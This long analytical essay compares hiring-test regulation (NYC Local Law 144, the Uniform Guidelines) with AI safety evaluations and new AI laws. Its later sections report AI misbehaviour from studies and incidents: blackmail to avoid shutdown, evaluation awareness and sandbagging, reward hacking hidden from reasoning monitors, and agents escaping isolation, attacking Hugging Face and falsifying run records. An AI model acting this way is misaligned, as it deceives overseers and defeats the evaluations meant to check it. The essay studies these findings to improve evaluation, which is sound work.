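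The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives an algorithm's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight would ordinarily fall outside the law, even if it uses the same software as a covered employer.

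For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The city calls this the impact ratio and describes the calculation as "consistent with" section 4 of the Uniform Guidelines.

For tools that only produce scores, the auditor finds the sample's median score, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest group's share. In the example below, 1,000 men and 1,000 women take an assessment, and the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

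| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 550 | 450 | .82 |
| Among the top 200 scores | 122 | 78 | .64 |

The audit would report .82. If the employer interviewed only the top 200, women would advance at less than two-thirds of the men's rate, and the required calculation would not show this. Employers often set a cutoff far above the median because they have many more applicants than jobs.

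### What the audit leaves out

The city's rule has no counterpart to the validation standards that begin in section 5 of the Uniform Guidelines. The auditor does not have to analyze the job, compare scores with performance, or find out what the tool measures. The city's own example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit". Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer would struggle to defend that score if it had adverse impact, because the employer would have to define the trait and show that the job needs it. The city's audit requires only counting the people in each group who scored above the median.

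| | Uniform Guidelines | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| What the ratio covers | One employer's hiring for one job | One tool, possibly across many employers and jobs |
| Warning level | Usually .80, adjusted for statistical significance | None |
| Duty if one group does much worse | Remove the difference, validate the procedure or justify it another way | None under this law |
| Evidence that scores predict performance | Normally required if there is adverse impact | Never required |
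| Who sees the results | Investigators and courts | Anyone who finds the web page |

The city improved on the 1978 rules by making results public, requiring an outside auditor, and adding combined categories such as Black women. But the ratio has fewer consequences under the city's law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no action, whatever the audit shows, and refers employers to other discrimination laws. Title VII still requires an employer to justify a tool with adverse impact, but somebody has to bring a claim first.

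The department also lets companies pool their data even if they use the tool for different jobs. Pooling of this kind hid adverse impact in the pymetrics records.

A program that scored people at random would do well in this audit and would also avoid having to be validated under the Uniform Guidelines. But even a tool with ratios of .50 can satisfy the city's law without any evidence that it works.

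The ratio is practical because an auditor can calculate it from the tool's output and applicants' demographic data, usually within days. A study of whether scores predict performance takes much longer, and most employers are too small to run one. But the lack of a requirement to show that scores predict performance matters most for newer tools, because vendors have published so little evidence that these tools do.

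### How employers have complied

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

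These low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool does not count as one. Of the 26 companies that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. The sample consisted mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of lower-paid workers.

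Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below .80. Employers with bad results had a reason not to publish, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below .80. This is more consistent with the earlier finding than it looks, because a full audit has 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across audits, about four audits in ten would contain at least one low ratio. The collection was also larger than the earlier one and covered a later period.

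Many of the audits had more basic problems. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. The researchers attribute this mainly to different interpretations of which groups to include in the comparison. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below .80. If they resembled the known applicants, which is more realistic, 28% could have been.

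The law also allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real results, and it sets no standards for that data. About 16% of the reports used it. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, so their ratios did not measure how the tool treats people.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings, which the Comptroller published in December 2025:

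- City staff had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.
- The auditors called the city's complaint line to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.
- Staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

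The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommended changes. Violations can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. The city's requirement was much simpler than a validity study, but its staff still missed most of the apparent faults.

The law also puts every duty on employers, although vendors usually build the tools and hold the data. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a vendor can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part in an audit. Section 9 of the Uniform Guidelines also held employers responsible for the tests they bought, but it required them to obtain evidence of validity, which gave vendors a commercial reason to produce it.

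### Federal guidance and SIOP's recommendations

The EEOC also began with the four-fifths ratio when it explained in May 2023 how Title VII applies to AI hiring tools. Its guidance, *Select Issues* (2023), did not have the force of law. The main example was a personality test scored by an algorithm, which white applicants passed at twice the rate of Black applicants. The EEOC repeated that the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and advised employers to ask vendors whether they had relied on it or on statistical significance. It added that an employer could be liable for a vendor's tool.

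The EEOC added that an employer might be liable if it considered a less discriminatory version of an algorithm during development and rejected it. Raghavan and colleagues had predicted this in 2019, reasoning that the law might require employers to use such versions once vendors could easily find them.

The document stated that it did not address whether a tool is a valid measure of job-related traits. The EEOC therefore issued no equivalent advice on validating an AI tool, and employers had to rely on the 1978 standards. In January 2025, shortly after President Trump took office, the agency removed its AI guidance from its website.

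In January 2023, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) published recommendations that hold AI-based assessments to the same standards as other selection tests. Scores should be valid predictors of job performance, stay consistent when the same person retakes the assessment, and be fair to different groups. Developers should also document their decisions so that others can check them.

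These standards are harder to apply to machine learning than to a written test. Under SIOP's general principles for selection tests, which Raghavan and colleagues quote, developers should "establish a clear rationale" for linking scores to performance. A psychologist who writes a reasoning test can explain why reasoning matters to the job, but a model that uses thousands of details from a game or video may rely on an unexplained correlation between reaction time and how long people stay in the job. That correlation may disappear with new applicants, or it may reflect a disability. Raghavan and colleagues suggested reconsidering the legal standards of validity for machine learning because a model could pass a statistical test for reasons that nobody would accept.

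Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the 2023 guidance, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that Title VII's rule against unjustified disparate impact is one of the few legal incentives for making sure that automated hiring tools work. She is right that Title VII requires more than the city's audit does, but the incentive applies only to tools with adverse impact. Once a vendor has adjusted a model until every group passes at a similar rate, neither that rule nor the city's law gives an employer much reason to check whether the model predicts job performance.

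## How far AI evaluations resemble employment tests

New York's auditors compare how a hiring tool scores different groups of people. Developers and researchers, by contrast, evaluate general-purpose AI models to learn what a model can do and what it is likely to do once people use it. Like the employment psychologists of the 1970s, they face the problem that a score is useful only if it supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

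### How evaluators build a test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into well-defended computer systems without expert help. Its evaluators would work through these steps:

1. State the claim they hope to support, for example that the model cannot do this.
2. Choose tasks that stand for the danger. They might collect programs with known security flaws and hide in each one a piece of text that the model can reach only by breaking in.
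3. Draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. They give the model tools, try different instructions, allow many attempts and sometimes train it further.
4. Score the results. Software can check whether the model found the hidden text, but a person or another AI model has to grade open-ended work.
5. Infer from the score what would happen in real use.

Evaluators call a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule a benchmark, and they use it to compare models.

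An employer validating a hiring test takes most of the same steps as an AI evaluator, but it seldom has to worry about getting the test-taker's best performance, because applicants want the job and try hard. A model may do badly because the evaluators gave it poor tools or unclear instructions, and the developer could then wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability.

### Ability, behavior and safeguards

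Evaluators run three broad kinds of test, and a good result means something different in each.

| Kind of test | What evaluators want to know | Nearest thing in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The most the model can do | A reasoning or typing test |
| Behavior | What the model tends to do when it has a choice | A personality questionnaire, or a check on past attendance |
| Safeguards | Whether people can get around the model's refusals, filters and monitoring | None |

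xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) makes much the same division, reporting separately on dual-use capabilities, "concerning propensities" and the potential for abuse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has separate parts on dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse and the model's alignment, including whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions.

The three kinds of test form a single argument. If a model clearly lacks a dangerous ability, its safeguards matter less. Once the developer can no longer rule out the ability, it has to show that the safeguards work. Anthropic reached that point in 2025, when it classified Claude Opus 4 as a model that could potentially help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous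 Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Behavior tests often put a model in an invented situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and adds new cases, including models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. Such a test shows that a model will do something under some conditions, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would do it in ordinary use, because researchers design the situations to bring out failures.

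### What the score measures

The ratio of selection rates is a simple measure of bias in hiring tools, but no such measure exists for "reasoning" or "deception." Psychologists call abilities like these constructs, meaning qualities that nobody can measure directly, so evaluators have to show that their tasks reflect them.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

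| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The figures are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. They also describe academic benchmarks, not the tests that developers run in private, which could be better or worse. The second row uses a lenient standard, since it counts authors who merely argued that their design captured what users want.

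The low figure for statistical tests recalls the mistake psychologists made before 1977, when they read differences between small studies as differences between workplaces. If one model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 70, the gap may be due to chance, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much about four times in ten.

AI evaluations can also repeat the sampling problems of employment tests. Albemarle's psychologist studied workers near the top of their lines of progression to justify tests for jobs near the bottom. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from AIME, a mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score would not predict how a model handles awkward ones.

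Few of these benchmarks would have met the 1978 rules. A developer could use the principle of section 14C to defend a coding test made of real programming jobs by its content, but would need other evidence for a test of "reasoning", the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks in the review.

Psychologists have a method for finding that evidence, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* relies on two checks. Benchmarks of the same ability should give similar results, which is convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than they agree with benchmarks of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. In the simplest model, each benchmark's scores reflect a shared ability plus error, and:

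expected correlation = loading₁ × loading₂

A loading is the correlation between one benchmark's scores and the underlying ability. If two mathematics benchmarks have loadings of .80 and .70, their scores across many models should correlate at about .56.

Here each model counts as only one case, as each worker did in a validity study. With 20 models, chance alone could put the observed correlation anywhere from about .16 to .80. Models from the same developer resemble one another, so 20 models may amount to fewer than 20 independent cases. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on benchmarks of quite different abilities rise together. Evaluators will therefore usually find it easier to show that two mathematics benchmarks agree than that they measure mathematics in particular.

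### Harms that nobody has observed

The strongest evidence for a hiring test is that people who scored higher went on to do the job better. Evaluators can sometimes get evidence like this. If a test is supposed to predict how often a model makes coding errors, the developer can compare the scores with records of real use.

For the worst harms, there are almost no real outcomes to compare evaluation results with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, written under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, estimates how much harm could result if the model helped someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The authors drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and their colleagues' judgment. They call the estimates "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data" and suggest using them to decide which scenarios deserve attention first.

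Precautions make it hard to check whether high scores on tests of dangerous abilities predict harm. When a model scores high, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back, so there is the least evidence about the models most likely to cause harm. Employers have a milder form of this problem. They never see how rejected applicants would have performed, but they can study the people they hired.

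Without data on outcomes, evaluators have to argue that their tasks resemble the dangerous work or measure an ability it requires. The Uniform Guidelines would have accepted the first argument only for tasks that closely matched the real work, which is often illegal or too dangerous to reproduce. For the second argument, they also called for criterion-related studies, which check whether test scores are related to performance on the job. A test for a catastrophe that has never happened could not have met that requirement.

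### What 300 clean trials prove

Evaluators might try 300 times to get a model to do something dangerous and find that it never does. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 300 trials are all clean is about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, 300 clean trials therefore rule out rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. In general, the cutoff is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

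| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

For an occasional rude answer, a limit of 1% may be good enough. For help with a biological weapon it is not.

Even that limit assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue because evaluators commonly run each scenario several times. If they ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and every run of a scenario came out the same way, they would have only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be 9.5%.

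The trials also have to resemble real use. If 2% of real requests are of a type the evaluators left out, and the model fails on half of those, it fails on at least 1% of real requests. Running more trials on the existing scenarios would not reveal those failures.

The average rate at which safeguards fail can mislead even when it is estimated correctly, because attackers do not send requests at random. If each new attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who succeeds can then reuse the method or share it.

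### Whether a result carries over

Developers also apply results to systems they did not test. xAI ran its evaluations of Grok 4 Fast on what it called a near-final version, not the one it released. Business customers use the model through an interface where xAI adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy and filters incoming requests. A result that depends on the reminder might not hold for a copy that runs without it. Customers may also add their own tools, data and instructions, and further training can change the model.

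Employment psychologists asked this question about workplaces, and most of the differences they had seen turned out to be chance. Evaluators can run the same check. Suppose a developer tests a model in five settings, with 100 trials in each, and counts 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 failures. The average failure rate is 4.4%, and at that rate chance alone would account for about 80% of the variation between the five results. Five settings are too few to settle whether the last one is more dangerous than the others, but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

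There are still good reasons to expect larger real differences between versions or deployments of an AI model than between two offices that hire clerks. A clerk has the same abilities after moving to another office, but a model that gains access to the internet, or to a program that runs code, can do things it could not do before. Hunter could testify that a test of mental ability worked almost everywhere because he had hundreds of studies from hundreds of workplaces. A developer that assumes a clean result will hold for every later version is making a similar claim without comparable evidence.

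AI evaluators have one advantage over the psychologists, who could only guess at what might make workplaces differ. A developer usually knows what changed between two versions of a system or two sets of tools, so it can test the effect of that change directly.

### Tests that go out of date

A hiring test could stay in use for decades. Duke Power adopted the Wonderlic in 1965, and Atlas Paper Box was defending its use of the same test in court in 1989. AI evaluations become outdated much faster, partly because evaluators keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do.

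The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators got from a model and what someone else could get with more effort. Extra attempts alone can make it large. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks with one try at each. If its chance of success is the same on every task and the tries are independent, it would solve 89% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. The 20% figure depends as much on the evaluators' decision to allow one try as on the model, and someone who wants to misuse the model will not stop at one. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers elicitation in separate sections for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation, which makes sense if the best technique depends on the task.

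Bean and colleagues note that standard benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning that the leading models get nearly everything right. A saturated benchmark cannot rank those models, just as a test that every applicant passes cannot help an employer choose among them. Saturation is more serious when the benchmark measures a dangerous ability. Low scores can support the claim that a model lacks the ability, but scores near 100% can show only that the model has passed the level the benchmark tests, and the developer needs a harder test to find out by how much.

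A developer can run every available test and still miss an important skill, because the right test may not exist yet. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it should not do, so it matters whether the model can control what that reasoning shows. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures the skill.

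### Models that recognize the test

Job applicants know when they are taking a test. AI models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, and this awareness may change how they behave.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on the internal activity of six models. For each model, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish evaluation prompts from prompts of ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, every model's probe would rank the evaluation prompt higher more than 70% of the time at the layer where it worked best, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models carry information that distinguishes tests from real use, but not that they act on it. The probes may also have picked up differences in style between the two sets of prompts. The researchers do not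 expect the problem to go away, since awareness appears to increase with a model's size.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains. The model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, which leads evaluators to underestimate how often it misbehaves. It may also behave badly because it has detected that the simulation has no real consequences, which leads them to overestimate how often it misbehaves. In an ability test, the worry is that the model will deliberately underperform, which Google's report discusses in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

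If the model in the earlier calculation recognized the test in 200 of the 300 trials and behaved better for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 1% to about 3%.

Job applicants also behave better when they know they are being tested, and many exaggerate on personality questionnaires. A validity study checks whether the scores predict job performance despite the exaggeration, so nobody has to measure the exaggeration itself. Evaluators of rare harms have no such study, so they have to judge how much a model's awareness of being tested changed the results.

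Researchers have tried to make tests harder to recognize. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes problems with the usual behavior tests. The situations are often unrealistic, and models may misbehave because they are following instructions or playing a role. The researchers instead use honeypots, a term from computer security for systems set up to lure attackers. While a model works on a realistic task, they give it an opportunity that would serve only a misaligned model, such as a chance to tamper with the monitor that reads its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

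### When developers train against the measure

A hiring vendor can adjust its model until every group passes at a similar rate, and the ratio of pass rates is then weak evidence of whether the tool is any good. A measure of AI behavior can become weak evidence in the same way if training rewards a model for doing well on it.

Google found a clear case by accident in a small training run, separate from any model it released. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning as well as in its answers. Evaluators call these shortcuts reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Cheng quotes the results from Google's report. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without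 mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Together, these figures imply that a monitor could see a decline in shortcuts while they were increasing. If shortcuts increased by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, but the number the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the model's reasoning would see a drop of a tenth, and someone who counted suspicious words would see a drop of more than half.

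In a similar Google run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why the company does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Employment testing has no close equivalent to what happened in the Google run, where the measure stopped tracking the behavior even though its name and method stayed the same. Employers in the 1970s renamed intelligence tests, but the scores meant the same as before.

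### Cheating during an evaluation

An incident in July 2026 raised a more basic doubt about whether evaluators can trust the record of a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI ran its agents on a benchmark of software break-ins, and some of the tasks were impossible because of faults that the benchmark's designers had not noticed. Agents that got one of these tasks often looked for a way to cheat.

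About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own runs. About 7% of the transcripts that METR's investigators examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

Each of these facts undermines a different part of the measurement. Failing an impossible task gives no information about an agent's ability, and an agent can pass one only by cheating. When agents share their work, their results are not independent, so 1,200 results may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Evaluators who grade by reading transcripts need those transcripts to be accurate.

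METR studied only agents that had joined in the messages, and one of the models was an unreleased one that OpenAI considered highly persistent, so the 7% does not describe models in general. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The incident does show that a model's conduct can depend on details of the test that evaluators overlooked, such as a broken task or a service that several agents share.

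### Where the comparison fails

Much of the argument over the Uniform Guidelines was about employers too small to run a useful study. AI has a handful of leading developers, and they can copy a model, reset it and run it thousands of times. This lets them reduce chance error far more easily than any employer could, so small samples are a poor excuse for a weak evaluation. Small samples are still a problem for research that compares models, because there are so few models.

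Because there are few AI developers, control over the evidence is also concentrated. An employer held its own records, but universities, test publishers and other employers with similar jobs could run studies. Only OpenAI had the transcripts of its agents. It let two METR staff members and a colleague from another research group work at its offices for six days, and it could remove non-public information from what they published. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It reported that the company was forthcoming. Its investigators admitted that they had also weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

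AI models also change faster than jobs do. An employer can follow new workers for a year and still be hiring for the same job when the results come in. In 2025 Google was publishing safety reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by October 2026 it had reached Gemini 4 Argon, after Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. A year-long study would describe a model that the developer had already replaced. Even reports that involve no long study can arrive late. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the safety report came out weeks after the model did.

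Another difference is that an AI system may work against its own evaluation, for example by detecting that it is being tested, coordinating with other systems or altering the results. Psychologists had to deal with careless supervisors and nervous applicants, but a typing test did not have to allow for applicants interfering with it in these ways.

The four agencies also had the profession's 1974 *Standards* to copy. AI evaluators have no settled equivalent. Bean and colleagues say the science is in its early stages, with a "pressing need for shared standards and best practices", and offer a checklist. Developers therefore vary in what they publish. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had devoted 29 pages to an alignment assessment of one model, while another developer's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations. The 1974 text went out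 of date, but it gave the agencies a consensus to write down. Lawmakers who want a fixed method for AI evaluations would have to choose one that many evaluators do not use.

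## What AI laws now say about evaluations

The Uniform Guidelines gave employers a detailed method for validating a hiring test, but lawmakers writing rules for AI have mostly avoided prescribing one. The European Union and California already require developers of the most powerful models to assess the dangers of those models, and New York will from January 2027. All three leave the choice of tests to the developers, or to documents that officials can replace without amending the law. The laws differ more in what triggers the duty to assess, who judges the evidence, and how their text can be changed.

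### The largest models under the EU's AI Act

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. The strictest of these rules apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to do serious harm to public health, security or society. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also try to make the models misbehave and document these attempts.

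Article 55 of the EU AI Act calls for model evaluations that use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements can conflict, because a protocol becomes standard only after many people have agreed on it, and by then researchers may have something better. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer that followed newer professional advice did so at its own risk. Under Article 55, the risk falls on a developer that keeps using an old protocol, which could break the law even if the text hasn't changed. But Article 55 does not name any protocols, so a developer cannot be sure in advance that its methods are good enough.

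The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. BAUER GROUP's *Systemic Risk*, a company's working notes on the Act, lists GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Llama 3.1 405B among the models that the rules cover or may cover.

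The Act also tells the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can therefore adopt a change without first getting their agreement, whereas the four American agencies had to agree with one another before making any change to the 1978 rules.

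The Commission also judges the evidence, through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore rerun a developer's tests, whereas the person who read an American employer's validity study most closely was often a judge with no training in statistics.

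### The Code of Practice

Developers needed something more concrete than Article 55. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it agrees to take these steps:

1. Write a framework that defines levels of risk and states which levels the company will accept.
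2. Examine each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.
3. Evaluate the model for each danger with methods at least as good as the state of the art.
4. Compare the results with the risk levels, add safeguards, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Send the AI Office a report by the time the model reaches the EU market, and keep the report up to date.

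Under the chapter, an evaluation's results should reflect the model and not a flaw in the test (internal validity), carry over to real use (external validity), and be reproducible by others. Evaluators should draw out as much ability as a determined misuser could, and guard against models that hide what they can do. Developers should also bring in outside evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one that has already passed.

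These requirements identify the main problems that evaluators face but don't prescribe solutions. The Uniform Guidelines were much more specific, and even set the significance level. The Code's approach is clearly useful in a case like OpenAI's benchmark of software break-ins, which included impossible tasks. A reviewer asking about internal validity might have caught that fault, whereas a list of approved benchmarks would not have.

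Signing the Code is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that stays out has to show the Commission that it complies by other means. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage updates to the Code as appropriate, but sets no date for them.

### Presumption of conformity

The strongest protection EU law offers a developer is a presumption of conformity, which comes from following harmonised standards rather than the Code. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the company, but they have to show why the standard was not enough.

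The Uniform Guidelines offered nothing like this, since an employer could follow every provision and still lose in court. A harmonised standard can go out of date, as the 1974 *Standards* did, but the standards bodies can revise it without an amendment to the Act.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models by October 2026. It presents the Code as a comparable way to comply, although only a standard would bring the presumption of conformity. Developers of the largest models therefore have a published method to follow but less legal certainty than makers of toys or lifts. Since evaluators do not yet agree on methods, a standard written now could soon be out of date.

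### High-risk systems and late standards

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants. The provider must first choose measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. It must also state how accurate the system is and examine its data for bias. In most cases the provider checks its own compliance, and national authorities can investigate later.

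For hiring tools, the most important difference between the EU rule and the Uniform Guidelines is what triggers the duty to test. An American employer normally has to validate a test only if it has adverse impact, so a vendor that equalizes selection rates can avoid showing that its tool works. In the EU, using the software to choose among applicants is enough to trigger the duty. New York City's Local Law 144 imposes no such duty. A lenient measure of accuracy could still weaken the EU rule, since a vendor might show only that its software agrees with recruiters' past choices.

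These duties do not apply yet, largely because the standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval in June 2026 to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. The rules for hiring software and similar systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

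Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. She is right that the delay does not make the duties lighter, but there was a practical reason for it. Without standards, thousands of companies would have had to invent their own ways to comply, and national authorities would have judged them one by one. American employers in the 1970s at least had a method set in law, though their own experts were still revising it, while European companies had a legal duty and a deadline before experts had agreed on any method.

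### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later rounds of training. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The law's fuller duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also has to explain how the company uses outside evaluators and takes national and international standards into account. When the company releases a new model above the threshold, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments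 and their results.

Under SB 53, California does not approve the frameworks or prescribe any test. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. In such a case, the judge would mainly have to decide whether the company did what it had promised. That would avoid most of the work Judge Cook had in Atlas Paper Box, where he had to decide, with help from opposing experts, whether validity generalization was sound.

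A company can limit its obligations under SB 53 by promising little in its framework, because the law sets few minimums beyond the topics that a framework must cover. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that what developers published about safety evaluations varied enormously. The main pressure on a weak framework comes from outsiders who can read it. Outside scrutiny works better for a handful of famous developers than it did for employers in New York City, where students had to search hundreds of websites for bias audits.

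SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

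California requires a regular review, which the Uniform Guidelines did not. The legislature can still ignore the department's advice, so a review may not lead to a revision.

New York's RAISE Act follows the California model closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, legislators amended it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test, and also requires companies to publish their frameworks and follow them. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and publish annual reports, and it could build up expertise in evaluations.

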